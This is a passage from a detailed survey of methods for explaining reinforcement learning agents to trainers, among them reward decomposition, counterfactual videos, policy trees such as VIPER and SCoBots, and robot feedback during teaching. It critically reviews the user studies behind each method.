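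Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that earlier studies of this kind did not compare several methods on the same controlled set of faults. They cite Olson's result as a rise in "flaw identification" from 57% to 90%. Those numbers are correct, but they are the percentages of people who picked the faulty agent out of two. The 60% who could name the fault is more relevant to a trainer deciding what feedback to give next.

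## Explaining a choice by its expected consequences

An altered image can show what an agent reacts to, but not how much reward its choice is expected to bring. Q-values estimate that reward, but each is a single number. A trainer may see that the dog on the grid has a Q-value of 4 for one path and 3 for another without seeing why.

### Splitting the expected reward into parts

*Reward decomposition* gives the agent a separate Q-value for each named part of the reward. The designer first divides the reward, for example into steps taken, green cells and the yellow cell. During training, the agent receives a separate number for each part and learns to predict the future total of each. It then adds up the predictions and takes the action with the highest sum:

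$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c$ counts only rewards of type $c$. The $Q_c$ values add up to the ordinary Q-value because the reward at every step is the sum of the rewards of each type. But they must all be predicted for the same future behaviour. If the value for green cells were predicted as if the dog would do nothing but avoid green from now on, the sum would be too high.

Suppose a wall lengthens the way round the green cell to six steps, while the straight path still takes two. Two dogs might then have these Q-values:

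| Dog and action | Steps | Green | Yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A, up | −2 | −5 | 10 | 3 |
| Dog A, right | −6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Dog B, up | −2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Dog B, right | −6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Dog A's totals differ by only 1, but the parts show that it accepts four extra steps to avoid a green cell. Dog B has the same totals and also goes right, but it has learned nothing about green. It takes the detour because it underestimates its chance of reaching the yellow cell by the straight path. A trainer could not tell the two dogs apart by watching them or by reading only their totals.

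Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning, as Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) note in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The parts have an advantage over a saliency map as an explanation, because they are the numbers the agent uses to choose. They can still be wrong about the world, as dog B's are.

The method does not carry over directly to agents trained from human feedback, because a reward model trained on comparisons produces one number for each moment, with no named parts. Giving the network several outputs would not be enough, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on total reward. The model could shift reward from a "safety" output to a "speed" output without changing any predicted choice. A designer would have to build the parts in, perhaps by asking raters about safety and speed separately. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward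 Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon, Huber and colleagues, suggests finding ways to ask users which parts they have in mind, so that the division matches how they think about the task.

### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 students who had not trained the agent. None were majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. In the game, a tank must attack one of four targets, and it gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harming friends. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw saliency maps, a bar chart of the six parts of each Q-value, or both. At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions.

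Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The bars also helped people notice an unintended fault in the agent. During training the agent sometimes acted at random, which included attacking friends, and its Q-values still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. It therefore predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy. Its behaviour gave little sign of this, since it never seemed to attack a friend when it had another choice. Eight participants noticed the error, all of whom had seen the bars, though most of the people who saw the bars missed it.

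The prediction results were less favourable. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the choice of action matters. Their participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had not trained the agents, 127 for a highway game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward parts, such as speed and changing lanes, participants judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent between them. Half saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and half saw randomly chosen moments, in both groups with or without reward bars.

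People with bars did significantly better in both games. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people without bars. Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS may have helped in close cases. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rate was 55% with both, 44% with bars and random moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random moments alone.

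Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. Participants had to judge which part mattered more, and the bars show almost exactly that. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also derived the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show. The study is good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that the bars help them predict what an agent will do.

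### Showing the action that the agent did not take

Reward bars show what the agent expects, but not what would happen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) therefore shows a chosen action and its alternative side by side. At each step of a simulated drive, the paper's program, COViz, saves the current state and makes the agent take its second-best action. It lets the agent follow its normal policy for seven more steps, then restores the saved state and continues the original drive. In the video, a red rectangle splits off from the car and shows where the car would have gone after the second-best action.

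The program picks the scenes in which the agent values the two end points most differently. Choosing scenes by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, did not work here because the car usually corrected the forced action at once, so the two paths were almost identical.

Amitai and colleagues tested the videos on 115 Mechanical Turk workers, who had not trained the three agents. The workers saw four scenes per agent and said which of two reward parts the agent prioritized. On average, they answered correctly 31% of the time with ordinary clips, 42% with COViz, 45% with reward bars and 64% with COViz and bars together. The combination was significantly better than any of the others. Guessing between two answers would average 50%, so COViz or bars alone can have beaten guessing, as Amitai and colleagues report, only if participants had a further answer to choose from.

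The gain from combining the explanations may not be due to the videos. People who saw only bars got them for the chosen action, while people who saw both explanations also got bars for the alternative action. Comparing the two sets of bars might have been enough to produce the gain. A group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown whether it was.

In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations, and the combination again did best, with a score of 0.63. Participants always saw it last, so practice may have helped. But 53% liked it least, and 57% preferred the videos alone, which had produced the lowest score. One participant found the combination too confusing.

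### When a reward will arrive and where it comes from

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time. In *temporal reward decomposition*, the agent predicts each of its next $N$ rewards separately. On the original grid, where the way round takes four steps, the dog would predict −6 and 9 for going up, and −1, −1, −1 and 9 for going right. The totals are still 3 and 6, but a reader can now see that the entire penalty on the straight path comes at the first step.

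A trainer can also use the numbers to judge how confident the agent is. If the dog predicted 4 instead of 9 for the last step, a trainer who knew that the yellow cell was worth 10 could conclude that the dog put its chance of reaching that cell at only 50%. Towers and colleagues also use the method to measure how much an input matters to rewards at different times.

This method divides expected reward by time, so it doesn't need named reward components and could in principle work with a reward learned from comparisons. The numbers would be harder to interpret, since such a reward has no fixed scale. A low prediction could mean either a small reward or a large but unlikely one.

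*Experiential explanations* describe the sources of reward in words. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network for each source, such as the goal or a dangerous object, and leave the agent itself unchanged. The network learns from the agent's own experience how strongly its source affects each state and action:

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

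Here $r_c$ is the reward that source $c$ has just given, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ makes the influence fade with distance. In the grid experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.5. If stepping on green carried a penalty of 5 and ended the game, the influence of green would be 5 at that step, 2.5 one step earlier and 1.25 two steps earlier.

When a user asks why the agent did not go up, the program simulates both paths and averages each influence along them. It then fills in a sentence, such as one saying that the way up passes close to the dangerous blue squares and the way down feels safer.

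Eighty-one people recruited online, who had not trained the agent, predicted whether it would go up or down past some coloured shapes. Nobody knew at first which shapes were dangerous, and the program made everyone's first guess wrong. Of the people who then saw an experiential explanation, 85.7% got the next two predictions right, compared with 66.7% of those who saw average Q-values, 63.2% of those who saw a map of the agent's values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the experiential and no-explanation groups was statistically significant. The experiential explanation was also the only one that named the dangerous objects, which may largely explain its advantage.

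The sentence may not be true of the agent, because the extra networks learn from the rewards and the agent may not have learned the same thing from them. If a dog had failed to learn that green is bad, a network trained on the same penalties might still have learned it, and the explanation would wrongly describe the dog as cautious about green. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked for this by using the combined influences to choose actions. These matched the agent's actions 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time where the influences were strongest.

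### Showing the world that the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) instead shows the user how the world would have to look for the agent to do what the user expected. The agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. Suppose the user expected the agent to pick something up, but it walked past. The world model first predicts the scene that would have followed the expected action. A second network, trained on the same recordings as the world model but in reverse order, then predicts the scene that should have come before it. The user sees this scene next to the real one and can compare the two.

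The method needs no named rewards, so it could work for an agent trained from human feedback if that agent also learned a world model. But the reverse network learns only which scenes tend to come before others. Its training does not check whether the agent would choose the expected action in the scenes the network produces. The Space Invaders images were also made without this check, and in most of them the agent did not choose the expected action.

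Singh and colleagues tested the method on 70 people recruited online, who had not trained the agents. They trained four agents on one fixed map, so that each could follow a fictional coffee recipe there but would probably fail on any other map, and then changed the map. All participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, the scene the agent had expected. The other 33 were the control group. Everyone then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

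| Change to the map | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four together | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant in every case, and the explanation group took no longer and found the task less demanding.

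However, the agents had encountered only one map, so the scenes they expected looked roughly like that map before it was changed. People given explanations could spot the change by comparing these scenes with the new map, while the control group never saw the original. A control group shown a picture of the original map might have done just as well without any explanation of the agent. The explanation group also reported more trust, which is a doubtful benefit if that trust extended to agents that had just failed four times.

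### Inspecting the futures that an agent considers

Some agents work out possible futures before they act. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes one that Lam, Lin and colleagues built for Tug of War, a two-player strategy game based on StarCraft 2. The game has two lanes, and each player has a base at the end of each lane. Every 30 seconds the players spend money on buildings that produce troops, which then march and fight by themselves.

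The agent has three learned parts. One ranks the possible actions, one predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and one estimates the chance of winning from a given state. At each decision, the agent considers its 20 most promising actions and the opponent's 10 most promising replies to each. It predicts the results, then looks one round further with five actions and three replies to each. This produces a *search tree* of up to 3,000 futures. The agent assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the agent. For example, if one action leads to an 80% or 40% chance of winning, depending on the reply, and another leads to 60% or 55%, the agent takes the second because its lowest chance is higher.

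A person can check a single prediction against the rules of the game, even though no one could follow the whole tree. Since the method of combining the predictions is sound, a bad decision must come from a wrong prediction or a wrong estimate.

Five developers and designers of the system spent about four hours looking for such errors in 13 games that the agent had lost. They concentrated on moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning fell sharply. In one case the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow. In another it predicted troops of a type that the enemy had no building to produce. It also planned moves for a round after its own predicted defeat. The developers then wrote a script to search for predicted increases in base health and found them in four of six lost games.

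These people had built the agent, so, like trainers, they knew what it was supposed to do. But they knew far more about how it worked than someone who had only rated its behaviour.

### Turning one error into a rule

The script led to a more general method. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList, a technique for testing language software, to agents that plan. The user writes a rule, and the program searches all the stored trees for violations. A rule can forbid a state, such as troops without a building to produce them, or a change, such as a base gaining more than 5 points of health. It can also require a symmetry, such as the predictions swapping when the two lanes swap places.

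The developers applied this to one lost game. In 26,540 of the 103,520 changes it predicted, the agent had the enemy's top base gaining health. Yet this agent won 80% to 90% of its games, so a false prediction does not necessarily lead to a bad move. A more important problem for a trainer is an agent that predicts the future perfectly but pursues the wrong outcome, since it breaks none of these rules.

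Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but had never seen this agent, also tried the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described something suspicious, and 16 were wrong. About two thirds of the usable rules were not variations on examples the students had seen. The study had no comparison group, and nobody used the results to improve the agent.

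Both tools need states that a person can read. Some strong planning agents, such as MuZero, search through learned internal codes, and Lam and colleagues know of no reliable way to translate these into readable terms.

### Reviewing decisions step by step

People may also need help using a search tree. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 22 students without AI training. Eleven saw explanations with a search tree and reported nine errors in the agent's reasoning, while the other eleven, whose explanations did not look ahead, reported four. But the students had to invent their own way of going through the material, which took effort away from understanding the agent.

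The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for discussing soldiers' decisions. In their version, AAR/AI, a facilitator explains the task and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator and the person judging the agent discuss what should happen. That person then describes what happened and why, and notes what they learned. At the end, they draw conclusions from all the decisions.

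Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this on 65 people who played strategy games but had no training in AI and had not trained the agent. Everyone watched the Tug of War agent lose a game and looked for problems in the same search trees for two of its decisions. The trees contained ten faults of kinds that the agent had developed by itself, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. The 33 people in the review group answered the review questions, finished each row of the tree before starting the next, and could label the problems they found. The 32 people in the control group searched however they liked.

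| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the review group did better on every fault. On average, the review group found about three times as many faults. Khanna and colleagues say the review made people almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

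Since everyone saw the same explanation, the gain came from how people used it. The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, and they could not skip around in the interface. Some of the gain may therefore have come from searching more thoroughly, which an instruction to check every row might also have achieved. Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and more than four fifths of their reports were false alarms. Khanna and colleagues attribute part of this to the two-hour limit. They had also avoided telling participants what counted as a fault.

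## Policies written as trees, rules or named concepts

Participants in Khanna and colleagues' study could read what the Tug of War agent expected to happen, but not the networks that produced those expectations. Designers can also write the policy itself in a form people can read. For the dog on the grid, a decision tree might test whether the next cell is green and, if so, whether going around it adds fewer than five steps. Such a tree is like the reward trees described earlier, but each leaf contains an action instead of a reward.

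### Readable agents and readable copies

A designer can make the agent readable from the start by using a tree to choose its actions, or train an ordinary network and then fit a tree that imitates it. Saulières counts 54 works that build readable policies directly and 34 that make readable copies.

A tree that controls the agent is by definition a faithful description of the agent's policy, although people may still misread it. A copy of a neural network is a separate policy, and its faults may differ from the network's. These differences stop mattering only if the designer replaces the network with the copy.

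Copying a tree from a network is popular partly because trees are hard to train directly. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a tree by reinforcement learning on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. It scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. A tree copied from a network scored the full 200 using a single yes-or-no test.

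*Differentiable policy trees* are one way to avoid this difficulty. Saulières describes a version by Silva and colleagues in which the questions have gradual answers, as in Kalra and Brown's reward trees, but the leaves hold Q-values or action probabilities. After training, the program converts the questions into yes-or-no ones. The tree that people read is therefore an approximation of the trained one and may sometimes act differently.

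*Programmatic policies* are short programs, which can contain loops and conditions. One method in Saulières's survey searches for a program that imitates a trained network. Another alternates between improving a network by ordinary training and finding the program closest to it. Bastani and colleagues note that in early work, networks outperformed these readable programs even at balancing a pole.

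### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, runs the trained network, records each state and the action the network chose, and fits a decision tree to these pairs. When VIPER then runs the tree, the tree's mistakes lead it into states the network never visited, which is the usual weakness of training one policy to copy another. VIPER therefore finds the action the network would have chosen in each new state, adds these pairs to the data and fits another tree. For the Atari game Pong, it went through 80 rounds of ten games each and kept the best tree.

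VIPER does not treat all states equally. Before fitting each tree, it draws a sample of the recorded states, and the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the reward from following its own policy, so the formula measures how much reward the worst possible mistake would lose. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same number that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. In the earlier example it was 7 for the dog in the corridor and 2 on open ground, so VIPER would sample the corridor 3.5 times as often. A small tree then uses its few questions where mistakes lose the most reward. If the network has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the network's action probabilities instead, so it could also copy an agent trained with COACH.

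The Pong tree had 769 nodes and won every point, as the network did. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. Even 769 nodes are a lot to read, and the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the rules behind a single decision in a deep VIPER tree but cannot do the tree's calculations themselves. Such a tree provides a local explanation of any decision but little global explanation of the policy.

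Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because a computer can prove things about them. They built a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent and extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. A program that searches for exceptions to a logical formula then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered and could miss it. They found the bad decision in the tree, added one question at the top to prevent it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

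The original network did not make this mistake, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. Someone reading the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network made it too. The repair improved the tree but did not change the network.

### Measuring how close a copy is

The simplest measure of a copy's fidelity is the share of recorded states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. A copy can score well on this measure and still differ from the agent in the states that matter. If an agent goes wrong in a situation that makes up 1% of its steps, a copy that acts sensibly there and matches the agent everywhere else has a fidelity of 99%, but people who read the copy won't see the agent's fault.

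VIPER's weighting helps only where the network predicts that a mistake would greatly reduce reward. If a dog has never learned that green is bad, the corridor gets little weight, as it did with HIGHLIGHTS, and a small tree may omit it.

A second test is to let the copy act and see how well it does. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) did this for networks trained on CartPole. It described each state with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the pole was falling to the left, and counted how often the network took each action in each combination. The most frequent action served as the explanation for a state, so the explanations could also be run as a policy. This policy often dropped the pole because the ten facts could not describe a pole that leans but is kept steady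 by the cart's motion. With two more facts, the copies succeeded in 78.2% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the networks.

Yet the copies did not behave much like the networks. On the same runs, the correlation between how far each moved the cart was only 0.26. For networks with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the copies performed above 80% while the networks stayed below it, so someone who read one of these copies would have been reading a better policy than the one in use.

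### Turning sentences back into rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to explanations in plain language. The researchers' program records about 10,000 steps of a trained agent and converts each number in a state into a level, such as low, medium or high. A user can ask, for example, when the agent will tilt an antenna upwards. A language model turns the question into a database search. The program then sorts the matching states into groups, keeps the most common groups, and lists what the states in each have in common. It uses a fixed template to write the answer. The researchers also tried having language models write the answer from the data, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

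To check the answers, the program turns them back into rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". When the same condition appears under several actions, the program picks the action the agent took most often when that condition held. The rules can then be tested on the recorded states, to measure how often they agree with the agent, and in the environment.

In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the rules agreed with the agent on up to 94% of steps and could reach the goal. In CartPole, they agreed on about 73% of steps but balanced the pole poorly. The rules also did badly at landing a spacecraft. Terra and colleagues blame the poor performance on a few wrong actions at critical moments.

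In a simulation of mobile-phone antennas, the set of rules that agreed with the agent more often earned less reward. It agreed with the agent on 80% of steps and earned an average reward of 5.05 on a scale up to 10. A simpler set agreed on only 70% of steps but earned 5.44, close to the agent's own 5.54. Good results in the environment therefore do not show that an explanation is true of the agent.

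Agreement was highest when the program used only the most common 70% of states in each group. Discarding the rest makes the explanations more accurate on average, but a trainer looking for rare failures would want to see the discarded states. No people took part in these tests, so it is unknown whether anyone could have found a fault by reading the answers.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

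A copy made from screen images would have to ask about pixels. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead make the agent decide in terms of named concepts. Their agents, SCoBots, work in three stages:

- An extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. In the experiments this information came from the game's memory and was nearly perfect.
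- A set of functions chosen by people calculates relations between the objects, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle.
- A small network learns to act on these concepts alone, and VIPER turns it into a tree.

The middle stage is called a *concept bottleneck* because all information must pass through it to reach the final decision. The tree is copied from the small network and is itself the policy that plays, so reading it shows what the agent does. On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better.

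In Pong, the researchers traced one decision through the tree and found that it compared the heights of the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

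To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents had marked the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable. As with the CoinRun agents, anyone who watched only the normal game would have seen the agents play well.

The researchers repaired the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained on the shorter list could play whether or not the opponent was visible. This is unusually good evidence that reading a policy is useful, since nobody had planted the fault and the reading led to both a test and a repair. But the people who read the policy had designed the system, and they did not ask anyone else to find the fault.

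A second case shows why a trainer needs to know whether the policy or the reward is at fault. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. The agent's tree showed it pursuing the monkeys. The reward favoured this behaviour, so removing a concept would not have helped. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

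Readers of a tree or rule set can only find what its concepts can express. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Atari Pong had inputs describing the ball and the player's own paddle, but not the opponent. If the network they copied had been following the opponent, the tree would have had to imitate this using the ball's position, and the agent would have seemed to be watching the ball. SCoBots' concepts also have gaps. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they do not include the layout of the maze.

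### Making the game easier

The hidden opponent raised the question of how many other agents depend on something they should not need. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 Atari games. Most of the changes should make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one version stops all the cars. A lower score in a harder game could simply reflect the difficulty, but failing to cross a road with no moving traffic suggests that the agent had learned something other than avoiding cars.

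About 130 people recruited online each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and its altered version for 15 more. They did not judge any agent. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, whose altered version had a new maze. The scores of IMPALA, the deep method that coped best, fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

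SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of all the agents, about 20%. Colour changes hardly affected them because their decisions use named objects. Many changes to the rules of play still hurt them, which shows that a readable policy can rely on coincidences too.

The comparison somewhat favours people. People always played the altered game last, after more practice. Blüml and colleagues also chose these 15 changes because most agents did badly on them and because they expected people to cope, so the study does not show how often a random change would make an agent play badly. Each agent had also trained on one unchanging game, so little in its training rewarded learning anything more general.

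Trainers can run such tests without access to the policy. However, a falling score shows only that the agent depended on something that changed. In Pong, the tree suggested what to change, and testing in the altered game confirmed that the agent depended on it.

### Overriding weak decisions

Rules taken from a policy can also help improve it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes LEGIBLE, a method for finding cases where an agent has learned something in one situation but not in similar ones. LEGIBLE records 600 games and extracts rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids. It keeps only rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of states. One rule from Pac-Man was not to go north if there is a wall and no food to the north.

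A person supplies the symmetries of the game, for example that what holds for north should also hold for east, south and west. The program uses these to rewrite each rule, then runs the agent under the new rules. A rule about what to do overrides the agent's choice, and a rule about what to avoid blocks that action. If the agent then earns significantly more reward, the rule describes a weakness in the agent. Some Pac-Man agents did better when the program stopped them from walking into walls, which they had not fully learned to avoid in every direction.

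In the six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 2% of random interventions. In five driving tasks, 5% to 16% of the rule sets did. Chance could produce a few per cent at the significance threshold Tappler and colleagues used, so the lowest of these figures is weak evidence. In three driving tasks, randomly generated rules exposed more weaknesses than the extracted ones, but random rules have no common origin that would explain what is wrong.

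Combining the useful rules improved the agents without retraining. In the full-size Pac-Man level, the average score rose from 1,591 to 2,014, while agents trained for twice as long scored 1,552. In one driving task, it rose from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after the longer training.

LEGIBLE defines a weakness as a decision that reduces reward, which is a problem if the reward is wrong. In Kangaroo, a rule that kept the agent away from the monkeys would lower its score, so LEGIBLE would discard the rule. A trainer could replace the score with their own judgement of the resulting behaviour, but Tappler and colleagues did not test this, and no users took part in their experiments.

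### Whether people can check what they can read

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that called policies or plans written in formal logic interpretable. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone but their own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to prove that systems behave correctly. The participants had not trained an agent, and the researchers wrote the material for the experiment.

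Each participant judged 30 sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules limited what the team could do over time, for example by requiring it to reach the flag and always avoid its opponents. A set was valid only if every plan it allowed would win. If a set was invalid, participants had to say whether it allowed no plan or allowed one that could lose. They received a small payment for each correct answer.

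On average, participants got 45% right. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who called everything valid would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to call rules valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

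The rules appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or a decision tree. People preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect how often they were right, so perceived usability was again a poor guide to usefulness. Terra and colleagues likewise cite research in which people preferred text explanations, and other work in which such explanations led people to rely too much on the AI.

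People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher. But they were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong.

A policy tree may be easier to check in one respect, because it gives a single action for each state, while the rules in this study allowed many plans. The reader still has to search for the state in which that action is wrong. A trainer who asked only whether the agent could win at Pong would approve the rule "Move the paddle to the height of the opponent's", because it does win. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several sets of rules and asking which one is valid, so that they cannot just agree with the set they are shown. They also suggest showing examples of the behaviour that the rules produce. Their experiment included neither idea.

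## Telling the trainer what has been learned during training

Reading a finished policy can reveal faults only after most of the teaching is done. If trainers could see what an agent was learning as they taught it, they could adjust their feedback accordingly. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the obstacle as a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. For example, someone who has shown a robot arm how to attach one chair leg does not know whether it could attach the others.

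*Implicit* and *explicit* communication can both help a trainer understand what a robot has learned. In implicit communication, the trainer watches the robot, answers its questions or corrects it, and draws conclusions from what it does. In explicit communication, a program turns part of the learned model into a separate signal, such as a sentence or a marker on a screen.

Most training from human feedback already shows the trainer some of what the agent has learned, usually as a side effect. Christiano and colleagues' raters, for example, saw new clips as the agent improved. But designers generally try to reduce the feedback an agent needs, and a trainer who gives less feedback also sees less of the agent. If the agent learns from many corrections at once, the trainer may not be able to tell which of them changed its behaviour.

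The participants in this research usually teach the robot themselves, so they resemble real trainers more closely than the people who judged finished agents did. However, the researchers often decide what the participants should teach and what the robot gets wrong.

### Looking where the object should go

Human students nod, frown and look at things during a lesson, and their teachers adjust. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a robot gives its teacher simple feedback by looking at things. A person teaches the robot to tidy up by putting objects into bins, and whenever the person picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go. This adds no time to the lesson and leaves the person in charge. Earlier studies had found that people can become frustrated when a robot takes control by asking questions.

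The robot infers a reward from the demonstrations. It keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each of about a thousand possible rewards $\theta$ and raises the probability of those that fit what the person does. To predict the next action, it averages over all of them:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{\theta} p(a \mid s,\theta)\, b(\theta)$$

Here $p(a \mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that someone who wanted $\theta$ would take action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.7 to "use the nearest bin" and 0.3 to "use the bin of the same shape". The person picks up a round object whose nearest bin is square. If people never made mistakes, the robot would predict the square bin with probability 0.7 and turn towards it at 70% of its top speed. The person now knows that an example of the shape rule would be useful.

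Eighty-seven people from Mechanical Turk taught a virtual learner to sort objects into bins. The learner moved to the bin where it thought an object belonged and announced its guess. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants knew these rules and had to teach them with as few examples as possible. Each person taught one of three kinds of learner, first without feedback and then with it. Afterwards, the researchers compared how well people thought the learner understood each rule with how well it sorted the objects.

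| Kind of learner | Effect of feedback on the trainer's estimate | Effect on the learner's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No initial expectations | More accurate for both rules | No difference |
| Strongly expected the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| Had no information about shape | More accurate for the outer ring | Worse |

Like the feeding robot whose reward model had no information about the food, the learner without information about shape had a fault that more teaching could not repair. With feedback, people gave examples for longer before they realised this, and the learner ended up sorting worse. But they had a better idea of what it could not do, so in practice they would know to stop teaching and get the missing information added.

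Every participant taught first without feedback and then with it, so practice may account for some of the gains. Huang and colleagues chose this order because participants who saw the feedback first would already have known how the learner worked when they taught without it.

They then repeated the task with a real robot that turned its head towards the bin. Seventeen students taught a version that expected every object to go into the nearest bin, and nobody explained the head movements to them. Nine students worked out that the movements reflected what the robot believed. The rest thought it was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. Feedback led the nine to give more examples of the shape rule and to estimate more accurately how well the robot understood the other rule. It also improved the robot's sorting. Feedback had none of these effects among the rest. The nine may have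 been more attentive teachers in general, but the result suggests that a signal is of little use if the trainer has to guess what it means. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed, and showing confidence through speed had not significantly improved the teaching in the online study either.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

When a robot learns from comparisons, the options it offers also give its trainer an impression of what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height as quickly as possible, it might ask the person to choose between a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes correctly and one that stays high and puts them in the wrong place. The choice gives the robot a lot of information about height, but the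 person may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

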